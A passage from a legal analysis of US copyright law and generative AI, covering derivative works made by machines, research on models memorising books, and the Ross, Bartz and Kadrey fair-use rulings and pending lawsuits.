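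Farris relied partly on *Kalem v. Harper*, a 1911 Supreme Court case about a film of the novel *Ben-Hur*. The Court found that the film infringed the book's copyright, although the copyright statute did not yet list films among the works it protected. The case is close to the AI problem because the adaptation fell outside the categories that copyright covered. This reasoning has limits as authority, because *Kalem* came 65 years before Congress wrote the current definition of a derivative work, and because the Ninth Circuit ruled for Galoob and so did not need to rule on unprotectable derivative works.

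The rest of the statute favours Lee's reading. Section 101's definition of a compilation requires every compilation to be an original work of authorship. In the definition of a derivative work, Congress put those words only in the sentence about revisions and annotations, though it could have applied them to every derivative work. They exclude changes as small as a corrected comma, which is unnecessary for a translation of a whole novel.

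The opposing argument is that a work must be original to infringe as a derivative work. The Act defines "derivative work" once and uses the term both for what an owner can forbid and for what a new author can protect, so the term should mean the same thing in both uses, and new authors must show originality. But the legislative notes to section 103 say that a derivative work is copyrightable "if" it represents an original work of authorship, which suggests that some derivative works do not. This wording is only modest evidence against the argument, because the same sentence applies the condition to compilations, which are original by definition.

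A court could also require originality and still find that the French translation infringes. The trial judge in *Lee* used originality to exclude trivial changes. A machine translation has no human author, but it is not a trivial change, and a court could ask whether it would be original enough if a person had made it. This test would still exclude changes such as mounting a picture on a tile or framing it, without exempting changes just because a machine made them. None of these decisions considered generative AI, so the question remains open.

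Developers have one more argument, based on the word "work", which appears in both sentences of the definition. If only a human can create a work, a machine's text might not be a work at all. Farris pointed out that the Act never defines "work" by itself, and he refused to read a fixation requirement into the word. Another court could refuse to read in a human authorship requirement for similar reasons, though *Galoob* does not require it to.

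### How much the reproduction right already covers

The dispute over derivative works has limited practical effect because the reproduction right covers most of the same cases. That right extends to anything substantially similar to the protected work, even if the copy has no originality of its own. A near-verbatim passage, or a picture of a film character in a slightly different coat, can therefore infringe even if a machine cannot make a derivative work.

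The boundary between the reproduction right and the derivative-work right is unclear. According to Bracha, courts often do not say which one they are applying, and one leading treatise calls the derivative-work right superfluous. Copyright owners usually get mostly the same result whichever violation they prove. Bracha also credits Daniel Gervais with correctly predicting in 2022 that the derivative-work right would be important in AI cases. Plaintiffs have turned to it mainly because they hope it will cover more than the reproduction right does.

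In several lawsuits, plaintiffs argued that every output of a model is a derivative work because it is "based upon" the training data. Bracha gives the example of a generated picture of two footballers chasing a ball. The model could make it only because it had extracted patterns from many photographs, each of which contributed a little, but the picture may not contain any photograph's particular expression. Bracha argues that calling it a derivative work would give owners control over general patterns, which copyright leaves free for everyone. Judges have also been sceptical. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a judge found the allegation insufficient because the plaintiffs had not identified any output similar to their books.

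The U.S. Copyright Office likewise requires substantial similarity for derivative works, and cites several appeals court decisions that apply that test. If that is correct, an output that only distantly resembles a training work infringes neither right, whether a person or a machine made it. The uncertainty about machine authorship affects only cases where a machine has taken a substantial amount of protected expression and changed its form.

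Translation is the most important of these. Many nineteenth-century courts did not count a translation as a copy, because a "copy" then meant a close replica. Modern courts compare more than wording, so the French text would probably be substantially similar to Bartz's novel in its scenes, dialogue and order of events. But the owner would have to prove that similarity across two languages. The derivative-work right makes this simpler, because Congress named translation as an example of a derivative work. Films that an AI system makes from novels, or songs from poems, raise similar problems. Bracha would limit the derivative-work right to adaptations of this kind, which recast a whole work or its main part in a new medium. His test depends on what the new version contains, so it could apply to a machine's adaptation as easily as to a person's.

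A smaller gap involves adaptations that nobody records, since the reproduction right covers only fixed copies. An earpiece that speaks a French translation of an audiobook as it plays, and stores almost nothing, might not make a copy in the legal sense. The court in *Galoob* said that a derivative work need not be fixed to infringe, but that it must have a concrete or permanent form, which the Game Genie's temporary displays lacked. A court might therefore find that the earpiece infringes neither the reproduction right nor the derivative work right, without reaching the question of machine authorship. The *Galoob* court also thought that families who altered games at home were making fair use of them.

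### When a model repeats a memorised passage

These difficulties about derivative works do not arise if a model repeats a passage from its training data. The output is then a plain reproduction with no human author.

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation from extraction, which lawyers and journalists often confuse. Memorisation means that training data is stored in some form in the model's weights. Extraction means that the model reproduces that data as output. Extraction is the usual evidence of memorisation, but researchers normally require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, to rule out coincidence. A shorter phrase such as "two cups on the table" could appear in both a novel and an AI output by chance. Text that the model repeats from the user's prompt is not evidence of memorisation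 either.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed study of memorised books, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that Anthropic also downloaded. For overlapping passages throughout each book, the study gave a model 50 tokens of the text and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens, so a model that gives each correct token a 90% chance has only about a 0.5% chance (0.9<sup>50</sup>) of getting all 50 right. The study counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. A model rarely reaches that level on training text it has not memorised.

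Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, even in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024, had memorised almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and George Orwell's *1984*. Given only the first few words of the *Harry Potter* book, it produced a nearly exact copy of the whole novel, which is more than 300 pages long.

These results contradict simple claims by both sides. The model contained far more than general statistics about English, but the models did not contain complete copies of most books. The results also make it harder for authors to sue as a group, because the amount memorised differs by book and by model. An average rate of memorisation is weak evidence of whether a model infringes the copyright in a particular novel. Figures for models released by 2025 also don't show what a newer model has memorised, although Cooper writes that some leading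 commercial models have also memorised very large amounts of copyrighted text.

Suppose a user gets one chapter of *Harry Potter* from Llama in this way. Under the reasoning in *Thaler*, the machine's involvement creates no new copyright. The user contributed a few of J.K. Rowling's own words, and the occasional wrong word in the output is not authorship. But the text still has an owner, because Rowling's copyright covers the expression in it.

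Rowling would easily make out a prima facie case, because the chapter copies her original expression almost word for word. Her claim would rest on the reproduction right, so the court would not have to decide whether a machine can make a derivative work. It would still have to consider fair use and decide whether the user, the developer or both were responsible for the copy. The rule that machines cannot be authors does not answer either question.

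A claim about the model would need a separate analysis. If the weights contain the novel, they may be a copy of it, and one possible remedy for an infringing copy is destruction. Cooper and colleagues note that the fair use analysis could have different results for the training copies, the weights and the output, and they think the output is the least likely of the three to qualify. How easily users can obtain the passage might also matter. A 0.1% chance that a model will repeat a passage exactly is good scientific evidence that it has memorised the passage, but a user would need about 1,000 attempts to get one exact repetition, and a court might consider the practical risk small. The researchers caution, however, that in their later work a single attempt could often recover a nearly exact version of such a passage.

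The study also included *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 1 30B, an older model, had about a 35% chance of continuing one quotation from the novel word for word, so a user would need about three attempts on average to get it. Like the chapter of *Harry Potter*, the output would be memorised text with no new copyright. But Fitzgerald published the novel in 1925, and its US copyright expired at the end of 2020, so anyone in the United States can copy the passage without a licence.

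## What US courts have ruled about training

US judges have disagreed about when fair use lets a developer train on copyrighted works without a licence. In June 2025 two trial judges in California accepted a fair use defence for language models trained on books, for different reasons. In September 2026 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia rejected the defence for a legal search tool trained on a competitor's case summaries. The judges considered what the outputs contained and what the finished product was for, but none of their decisions depended on whether anyone owned the outputs.

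### How Ross trained a search tool on Westlaw

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research subscription service. Its editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judicial opinion, and link each one to the passage it summarises. They try to keep each headnote to 800 characters and generally follow the court's wording, but the headnote has to make sense to someone who hasn't read the opinion.

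Ross Intelligence built a system that let lawyers ask questions in plain language instead of typing keywords. It answered with passages from about ten million judicial opinions. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the Third Circuit, the appeals court in Philadelphia, that the system was not generative AI. It found existing passages and did not write new text.

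To teach its system which passages answer which questions, Ross hired LegalEase Solutions, which produced about 25,000 training memos with help from a subcontractor. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions because this was easier than starting from scratch. For example, a writer could turn the hypothetical headnote "A landlord who keeps a deposit must give the tenant written reasons" into the question "Must a landlord who keeps a deposit give written reasons?" The passage labelled "great" was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote, so Westlaw's editors had often supplied the question and identified its best answer.

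Ross advertised its product as an alternative to Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms switched. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Ross closed the following year and blamed the cost of the lawsuit.

The trial judge was Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge temporarily assigned to a trial court in Delaware. In 2023 he left fair use for a jury to decide, but in February 2025 he changed his mind and ruled for Thomson Reuters on part of the case. An expert for Ross had identified 2,830 headnotes that closely resembled the memo questions but differed significantly from the underlying opinions. Bibas compared the texts himself and found that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying of 2,243 of them. The law firm FKKS quotes him as saying he was "an ordinary user of Westlaw headnotes" and did not need an expert to judge the similarity.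 Thomson Reuters had sued over 21,787 headnotes in all (ABA Journal, 2025), and Bibas left the rest for trial.

Bibas then let the parties appeal before that trial. They asked the Third Circuit whether the headnotes were original enough for copyright and whether Ross's use of them was fair. Ross did not dispute that its contractors had copied headnotes or that it was responsible for what they did.

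### Were the headnotes protected at all?

Ross argued that a headnote is too close to the judicial opinion it summarises to have its own copyright. The Third Circuit disagreed, because Westlaw's editors chose the legal issue, facts and reasoning each headnote would cover, and how to word it. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes Montgomery-Reeves's finding that these choices showed the "minimal 'creative spark'" that copyright requires. None of the 2,243 headnotes repeated an opinion word for word, so the court left open whether one that did would qualify.

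Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises this part of the decision most sharply. The organisation, which had filed a brief supporting Ross, argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine. Under that doctrine, copyright does not protect an expression if there are only one or a few ways to express the underlying idea, because protecting the words would also protect the idea.

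Headnotes are a plausible case for merger, because an editor has to state a rule of law accurately in a few hundred characters and there may not be many good ways to do it. But the 2,243 headnotes fit the doctrine less well than most, because Bibas had selected them partly for how much they differed from the opinions. Each point could therefore be worded in at least one other way, though a court could still consider two or three wordings too few.

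This dispute matters mainly to developers who train on summaries of facts or law. If merger applied, they could copy the summaries without needing fair use. Merger would rarely help a developer who copied a novel, because a novelist has so many ways to write a scene.

### Why the Third Circuit rejected fair use

Ross's best argument was that its customers never saw a headnote. Westlaw displayed headnotes to lawyers, while Ross used them only in training. Ross asked the court whether fair use covered training for a search engine that "produced only non-infringing outputs", according to *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, a page on the site ChatGPT Is Eating the World that tracks the appeal.

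Montgomery-Reeves accepted that training "arguably presents a slight degree of difference in use". But she also considered its purpose, which was to use Westlaw's headnotes to build a Ross product that, like the headnotes, helps people find relevant law. The court therefore called the use "minimally transformative, at best", and the first fair use factor favoured Thomson Reuters.

The court distinguished two groups of earlier cases in which copying had been fair. In the Google Books cases, Google scanned whole libraries to create a search tool, which helped people find books and could lead them to buy one. Ross wanted its customers to stop using Westlaw. The other group was about software. In one case, a game company copied Sega's code to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. In another, *Google v. Oracle*, Google reused part of the Java programming language's code so that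 programmers could apply their existing skills to Android phones. The Third Circuit said that such copying had been necessary to reach functional elements that copyright doesn't protect. Ross could have written its questions from ten million free opinions instead, and the court wrote that "ease is not a justification for copying."

Bibas had made a similar distinction in 2025, and the law professor Matthew Sag had already objected to it. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), Sag observes that other smartphones worked without making life easy for Java programmers, so Google's copying was convenient, but Google could have built a phone without it. This is a good objection to treating necessity as the dividing line, and it applies to the appeals court's reasoning too. The software cases still differ from *Ross* because computer code serves a functional purpose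 and a headnote does not, a difference Bibas also relied on, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025).

The second factor slightly favoured Ross, because the headnotes were published and largely factual. On the third factor, Ross argued that it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. The court was not persuaded, because Ross had taken more than it needed and each headnote was a complete work. The 0.08% figure matches the 21,787 headnotes in the whole lawsuit, while the 2,243 in the appeal are about 0.008%.

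In the trial court, Bibas had decided the third factor in Ross's favour because Ross never showed the headnotes to the public. The Third Circuit decided it against Ross on the same outputs. Not showing users the copied text can therefore help a developer, but at least in the Third Circuit it doesn't make up for copying that was unnecessary and had no transformative purpose.

The fourth factor also favored Thomson Reuters, because Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw in Westlaw's own market. Ritti and Whitford (2026) reported in *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* that the judges had concentrated on this at the hearing in June. Ross lost despite arguing that its tool would widen public access to the law and that a ruling against it would hold back AI.

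The court doubted how much good faith still matters in fair use, but to whatever extent it does, Ross's conduct also counted against it. According to the court, Ross tried to get into Westlaw with the login of a law firm that had invested in Ross, after learning that this broke Westlaw's terms. One employee posed as a solo lawyer when asking about an account.

### Did the court rely on a market for training licences?

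Some reports describe the Third Circuit's ruling as much broader. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, writes that the court ruled out fair use wherever a market for licensing training data exists or is emerging. If that were correct, the decision would threaten almost every large AI developer, because many publishers now sell such licences.

Brinsa's account of the opinion, which goes through all four factors, does not support this. In that account, the court based its market-harm finding on substitution, meaning that customers could use Ross instead of Westlaw. Thomson Reuters did make the licensing argument, telling the appeals court that Ross had harmed both Westlaw subscriptions and an emerging market for training data, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*. Bibas had accepted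 both kinds of harm in 2025. Mills may have attributed Bibas's reasoning, or Thomson Reuters's argument, to the appeals court.

The two theories of harm would affect different developers. Harm through substitution depends on the product, so it is a more serious problem for a company that trains a legal research tool on a rival's legal research than for one that trains a spam filter on the same material. Harm to a licensing market doesn't depend on the product, because the owner loses a fee whatever the developer builds. Thomson Reuters had some evidence that headnotes were valuable for training, because it had used them to train its own AI search function. But affirming Bibas's result does not make every reason he gave part of the appeals court's holding.

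### What *Ross* shows about outputs that nobody owns

Ross lost, and the ownership of its outputs made no difference. Those outputs were passages from judicial opinions, which have no copyright, so Ross would have had a complete defence if uncopyrighted outputs excused the copying of training data.

However, judicial opinions lack copyright for a different reason from the picture in *Thaler*. An opinion is written by a human judge and may be highly original. The Supreme Court explained in 2020 that judges cannot be the authors, in the copyright sense, of what they write as part of their official duties, because nobody should own the law. The rule in *Thaler* also involves the word "author", but it concerns machines rather than public access to the law.

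This difference does not support the strict argument that developers need no license if their outputs have no copyright, because that argument did not depend on why the outputs have none. But *Ross* is weaker evidence against a fair use argument that depends specifically on the absence of a human author. People wrote every passage that Ross's system returned, so the Third Circuit had no reason to consider whether producing text without a human author is a better or worse purpose than producing text with one.

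Ross also never asked for a rule about unowned outputs. It argued that its outputs did not infringe, which would have been equally true if someone had owned the opinions and licensed them to Ross. The decision is therefore a counterexample to the strict argument, but the court did not discuss that argument.

### How far *Ross* reaches

*Ross* is the first decision by a US appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use. It upholds a win for Thomson Reuters that Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls a landmark victory. The decision binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. Most of the large lawsuits about generative AI are in California and New York, where judges may follow it but don't have to.

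Organisations on both sides treated the appeal as a test for the whole industry. Film studios, record companies and book publishers filed briefs for Thomson Reuters. Library associations, technology trade groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported Ross. The court described the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case". According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but copyright lawyers expected others to test its reasoning almost immediately in pending lawsuits.

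Madigan, whose organisation, the Copyright Alliance, had also filed a brief for Thomson Reuters, thinks the fair use analysis should worry generative AI companies. The court's treatment of the first factor gives this view some support. A developer can no longer count on winning that factor just because it used the works internally, since a court may judge the use by the purpose of the resulting product. For example, a company that trained a news-summary service on newspaper articles could face the argument that the articles and the service both exist to tell people the news.

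But the same reasoning may help the developer of a general-purpose model. People use such a model to fix code, draft letters and plan holidays, and a novel serves none of these purposes. If courts compare the product's purpose with the work's, the comparison in a case about novels will often look very different from the one in *Ross*. The Authors Alliance still thinks the decision did a disservice to fair use.

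Bibas had also limited his ruling, writing that "only non-generative AI is before me today". Sag found this distinction murky because Bibas did not explain why generating new text should change the analysis. Sag also thought Bibas should have addressed earlier cases that allowed copying for plagiarism detection and for computer analysis of library books. The defendants in those cases, like Ross, copied whole texts without showing them to readers for their expression. Unlike Ross's tool, theirs did not compete with the copied texts, which may be why those defendants won and Ross lost.

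Ross also drew the Third Circuit's attention to a US Department of Justice statement about AI, and Thomson Reuters answered that the statement did not support Ross's fair use defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. Judges may find the Department's reasoning persuasive, but they do not have to follow the executive branch's view when they interpret the Copyright Act.

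### *Bartz*: fair training and an unfair library

On 23 June 2025, more than a year before the Third Circuit ruled, Judge William Alsup ruled separately on whether fair use covered Anthropic's copies of books for training, its scans of printed books and its library of pirated books.

Alsup held that any copies made to train Anthropic's models were fair use. He called the training "quintessentially transformative". *Novel Ruling Offers Framework for ‘Fair Use’ of Copyrighted Material* (Winters and Mechling, 2025) singles out that phrase as a major development for generative AI. In Alsup's view, the models learned from the books to produce different text, much as an aspiring writer learns by reading.

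The scans of printed books were also fair, but for a different reason. Each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had bought, which saved space and made the text searchable without adding copies to the library or giving any to outsiders.

Alsup rejected fair use for the pirated copies in the library. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million and meant to keep them as a permanent, general-purpose collection. It kept books even after deciding not to train on them. Alsup ordered a trial over these copies and added that buying a book later, as Anthropic did with a print copy of *The Lost Night*, would not excuse the earlier theft, although it might reduce the damages.

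Alsup ruled that the training itself was fair use, but he strongly doubted that any developer could justify pirating books it could have bought just because it later put them to a fair use. Winters and Mechling read the ruling to mean that a developer loses fair use if it uses or keeps pirated copies for any purpose, including training. That is a sensible warning for a company to follow, but it goes a little further than what Alsup decided.

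The absence of infringing outputs was important to the training decision. Alsup wrote that the authors would have had a different case if users had received copies of their books from Claude, and that they could still bring one if that ever happened. His reasoning depended on whether users received the authors' expression, not on who, if anyone, owned Claude's outputs.

He also rejected the authors' two main arguments about market harm. He compared their complaint that a model would produce competing books to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would do so. On lost licensing fees, he said the Copyright Act did not entitle authors to a market for licensing their books as training data. Bibas had reached the opposite conclusion about licensing four months earlier.

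### The $1.5 billion settlement

The trial over the pirated library never took place. In July 2025 Alsup let the authors represent a class of copyright owners whose books were in two of the pirate libraries Anthropic had used. The next month the parties agreed to settle, and Anthropic promised to pay $1.5 billion for about 480,000 books, or a little over $3,000 per book. According to Mills, the court approved the settlement in July 2026.

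The risk of statutory damages explains why Anthropic would pay so much after winning on training. Under US law, a copyright owner who registered a work in time can choose these damages without proving any lost sale. They start at $750 per work and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 480,000 books, the minimum would have been $360 million and the maximum $72 billion.

Alsup had found the training fair before the settlement, and the remaining claim was about pirated library copies. A developer that had bought and scanned the same books would not have faced that claim. It is therefore misleading to call the settlement a benchmark for developers that train on unlicensed material, as Mills does. The payment is still a useful guide to the cost of settling for the many developers that did use pirated collections.

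Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files. The settlement released it only from claims about past conduct and did not cover claims about infringing outputs, so an author could still sue if Claude reproduced part of her novel. A settlement sets no legal precedent, and this one ended the prospect of an appeal, so no higher court reviewed Alsup's decision on training.

### *Kadrey*: a win for Meta on weak evidence

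Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in the same federal district. Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta over the training of its Llama models. Meta had discussed licences with publishers, then given up and downloaded books from pirate libraries.

Chhabria ruled that Meta's training on these authors' books was fair use, but he tried hard to limit the effect of his decision. He thought that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. He said Meta won because these authors "made the wrong arguments" and did not gather evidence for the right one. Since the case was not a class action, the decision did not stop other authors from suing Meta.

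He agreed with Alsup that the training was highly transformative. A novel's purpose is to be read, while Llama can translate a paragraph, write a computer program or edit an email. The authors therefore needed strong evidence of market harm, and they offered two main theories.

One of the thirteen authors' arguments was that Llama could reproduce parts of their books. Tests designed to make the model repeat its training data got no more than about 50 words from any of the books, which is too little to replace one. That finding covered only these authors' books. It would not necessarily help Meta against J.K. Rowling, because Llama 3.1 70B had largely memorised her first *Harry Potter* novel.

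The plaintiffs' other theory was that Meta had deprived them of licensing fees for training. Chhabria considered this circular. Anyone who makes fair use of a work without paying could have paid instead, so the owner can always claim a lost fee. If that loss counted, the fourth factor would favour the owner in every case. An owner can answer that a real market for training licences now exists, but the argument is still circular, because developers have less reason to buy a licence if the law doesn't require one.

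Chhabria thought a third theory, market dilution, would often succeed, but the authors had barely raised it and had no meaningful evidence for it.

Chhabria also disagreed with Alsup about pirated copies. Alsup had treated building the library as a separate use with its own purpose. Chhabria said that Meta's downloads had to be judged by their ultimate purpose, which was to train Llama. He thought piracy could still be relevant because it might show bad faith or help the pirate libraries operate, but the authors had little evidence that Meta's downloads had helped them. The facts also differed, because Anthropic had kept its books as a general library. Even so, the source of the training data could decide a similar case under Alsup's approach and have much less effect under Chhabria's.

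The ruling did not end the lawsuit, because the authors' claim that Meta had unlawfully distributed their books remained. Meta had used torrents, a file-sharing method in which people who download a file may also upload parts of it to others. The remaining claim complicated any attempt to appeal, because a party normally cannot appeal until the trial court has decided every claim. To appeal sooner, it needs the judge to enter judgment on part of the case or to certify a question for the appeals court, as Bibas did in *Ross*.

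### How the factors compare

The table shows which side each factor favoured.

| | *Ross*, trial court | *Ross*, appeals court | *Bartz*, training copies | *Bartz*, pirated library | *Kadrey*, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose of the use** | Owner | Owner | Developer | Owner | Developer |
| **Nature of the work** | Developer | Developer, slightly | Owner | Owner | Owner |
| **Amount copied** | Developer | Owner | Developer | Owner | Developer |
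| **Market effect** | Owner | Owner | Developer | Owner | Developer, on the evidence |

The side that won on the purpose of the use also won on market effect and won overall. The nature of the copied work had little influence. Ross lost although headnotes are largely factual, while Anthropic and Meta won on training although they had copied novels. If the lack of copyright in outputs is to change the result of a training case, it will therefore probably have to change how a judge sees the purpose of the training or its effect on the market.

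The results can be reconciled, because a court could rule against Ross, which copied a competitor's material to build a product with the same function, and still accept the training of a general-purpose language model. The judges' views on licensing are harder to reconcile. Bibas counted the loss of a potential market for training data against Ross, while both California judges refused to consider that kind of loss. These rulings do not bind other judges, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, could adopt either view.

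### Cases still undecided

Several pending cases involve evidence that the plaintiffs in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* lacked. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers are suing over song lyrics that they allege Claude reproduced for users. According to their complaint, a user who requested a song about the death of Buddy Holly received lyrics from Don McLean's "American Pie" without asking for that song. If the publishers can prove such outputs, they can distinguish *Bartz* on a point that Alsup considered important.

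In March 2025 the trial judge refused the publishers' request to stop Anthropic from training on their lyrics while the case continued, because they had not shown that they would suffer harm that money could not repair. The judge did not decide whether the training was fair use. The parties had already agreed that Anthropic would keep its existing filters against reproducing lyrics. The court scheduled further hearings for 21 and 30 October 2026.

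*New York Times v. OpenAI* also involves alleged copying in outputs. The newspaper sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and its complaint included many examples of ChatGPT's underlying model repeating long passages from its articles. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had used deceptive prompts to get these results. In April 2025 the judge allowed the main infringement claims to continue, and the case is now grouped with related lawsuits in the same New York court. The Times can also argue that a chatbot answering questions about the news competes with a newspaper, which would make its case more similar to *Ross* than a novelist's case would be.

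Some newer claims avoid the fair use dispute over training by focusing on how the developer got the material. Mills reports that Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026 under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that prohibits, among other things, bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works. A publisher could have such a claim even if a court considered the training itself fair, just as Anthropic still faced a claim over its pirated library after it won on training.

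*In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*, in California, is the pending case most directly connected to the output rulings. A group of authors sued MosaicML, a language model developer, and Databricks, which bought it, alleging that MosaicML trained its models on a dataset that included their books from the pirated Books3 collection. The authors cite *Thaler* to argue against fair use, on the theory that copying human works to produce text without a human author does not serve the purpose of copyright. The court has moved its next hearing to 18 December 2026.

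## The argument that fair use must serve human authors

Copyright owners in two lawsuits have used the output ruling against AI developers. They reverse the strict argument and argue that the lack of a human author counts against the developer, rather than excusing it from needing a licence.

Music publishers made this argument against Anthropic in *Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on 23 March, three weeks after the Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler*. The authors in *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation* also made it in 2026, when they opposed a request by MosaicML and Databricks for judgment without a trial. According to PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026), Judge Charles Breyer will consider that request at the December hearing, together with nine requests to file amicus briefs, which are briefs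 from people or groups who are not parties to a case but want to advise the court. One of the proposed briefs contains a detailed answer to the authors.

### How the argument gets from *Thaler* to fair use

The argument has four steps:

1. Copyright exists to encourage people to create.
2. Fair use is part of copyright law, so it exists for the same purpose.
3. Under *Thaler*, a machine's output is not a work of human authorship.
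4. Therefore, copying people's works to produce machine outputs does not serve the purpose of fair use.

A judge might take this argument seriously because fair use law already considers copyright's purposes. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose*, a 1994 case about a rap parody, the Supreme Court told judges to weigh the four factors together "in light of the purposes of copyright". If a use works against those purposes, that could count against it throughout the analysis.

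The Mosaic plaintiffs describe the Copyright Act's fundamental purpose as "the incentive for human creation", in a passage their opponents quote, and cite *Thaler* for the rule that only human works qualify for protection. The music publishers make the same argument at greater length. They quote the trial judge in *Thaler*, who wrote that encouraging human creation had been central to American copyright from the start. They add that the examples of fair use in section 107, such as criticism, teaching and scholarship, all involve human creativity. They also point out that Claude, unlike a songwriter, does not respond to economic incentives, which is close to what the D.C. Circuit said about the Creativity Machine. In their view, Anthropic copied lyrics that people wrote for a living and used them to make "uncopyrightable digital facsimiles of human authorship".

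In one of the publishers' examples, an advertiser gets the words for a jingle from Claude instead of paying a songwriter whose lyrics helped train it. The songwriter loses the fee, and the jingle may have no author.

This argument is more limited than the strict one. A judge who accepted it would give some weight to the AI outputs' lack of a human author, but could still find the training fair.

### Encouraging authors as an end or a means

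CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, answered the Mosaic authors in a brief it filed in August with A.I. Progress and NetChoice. The groups argue that the authors have mistaken a means for an end. The Constitution gives Congress power over copyright to "promote the Progress of Science and useful Arts", and the Supreme Court has said for nearly a century that rewarding authors is a way of benefiting the public. In *Twentieth Century Music v. Aiken*, a 1975 case about a restaurant that played the radio, the Court said that the "immediate effect" of copyright was a fair return for authors and its "ultimate aim" was to stimulate creativity for the public good.

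The music publishers quote the same language about creativity and the public good as confirmation that copyright exists to stimulate creativity, which they take to mean human creativity.

CCIA is right about the order of the two goals, but that doesn't defeat the argument. Congress chose to benefit the public by letting authors charge for their work. If a use makes it much harder to earn a living by writing, the public may eventually get fewer books, so a judge who cares only about the public still has a reason to protect authors' incentives. In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria wrote that copyright law is above all about "preserving the incentive for human beings to create". He still ruled for Meta for lack of evidence of market harm, so he used the purpose of copyright to determine what to look for, but it did not decide the case by itself.

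It is also unclear how much *Thaler* adds to a concern about incentives. If Congress changed the law so that anyone who typed a prompt owned the result, machine outputs would have legal authors, and the third step of the argument would fail. But the songwriter who lost the jingle would be no better off, because the advertiser would still use Claude and would now own the jingle too. The songwriter loses work to competition, whether or not the competing jingle is copyrighted.

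*Thaler* can matter when a judge weighs what the public gains. Copyright law has always allowed new writers to learn from older ones and compete with them, and the public gets new works of authorship in return. If a model's outputs are not works of authorship, the public gets less of what copyright exists to encourage. This argument is better than the one about incentives because it depends on the output ruling. CCIA answers that the public also benefits from things nobody owns. A plain-language explanation of a medical report is just as useful to a patient if it has no copyright, and anyone may copy it.

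### Fair uses that produced no new work

If fair use required a new work by a human author, several well-known cases would have come out differently. In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), the Supreme Court held that people could record television programmes at home to watch later. *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which supports Anthropic against the music publishers, cites an advertisement that told viewers they no longer had to miss *Kojak* because they were watching *Columbo*. A viewer who recorded *Kojak* added no expression and gained no new copyright, but the copying was still fair.

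Google Books is a similar example. Software, not a human author, produced its search results and its counts of how often certain words appeared in different periods. A federal appeals court in New York still found Google's scanning fair in 2015. Other courts have excused copying for image search engines and for a program that checks students' essays for plagiarism. EFF concludes that these uses served copyright's purposes "whether or not they were tied to the creation of new copyrightable works".

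Under these cases, a fair use need not produce a work with a human author. The publishers could reply that Google Books helped human authors indirectly, since readers found books to buy and scholars found sources to cite. But a novelist who asks a chatbot how a Victorian inquest worked also gets indirect help, so AI would meet that standard too.

*Sony* is a less useful precedent for AI developers than it first appears. In that case, home viewers recorded programmes they were already allowed to watch for free, and they did not sell the recordings. An AI developer makes the training copies itself and sells access to the model.

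Publishers have a better reply based on competition. The Association of American Publishers' *Motion for Leave to File an Amici Curiae Brief* (2026), filed in *Mosaic* with two other publishing groups, divides the older cases into those about tools that gave people information about the copied works and those about tools that helped people find them. None of those tools used the expression in the works to generate more expression. Unlike a search engine, a language model can write a rival to a novel. The Copyright Alliance (2026) makes a similar argument in the New York lawsuits against OpenAI and tries to distinguish the Google Books, image search and software cases.

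However, competition alone does not separate the older cases from AI training. CCIA cites two Ninth Circuit decisions that allowed copying by a competitor. In *Sony v. Connectix*, Connectix copied code from Sony's game console to build a rival gaming platform. In *Sega v. Accolade*, which the Third Circuit distinguished in *Ross*, Accolade's games for Sega's console were new expression and competed with Sega's own games.

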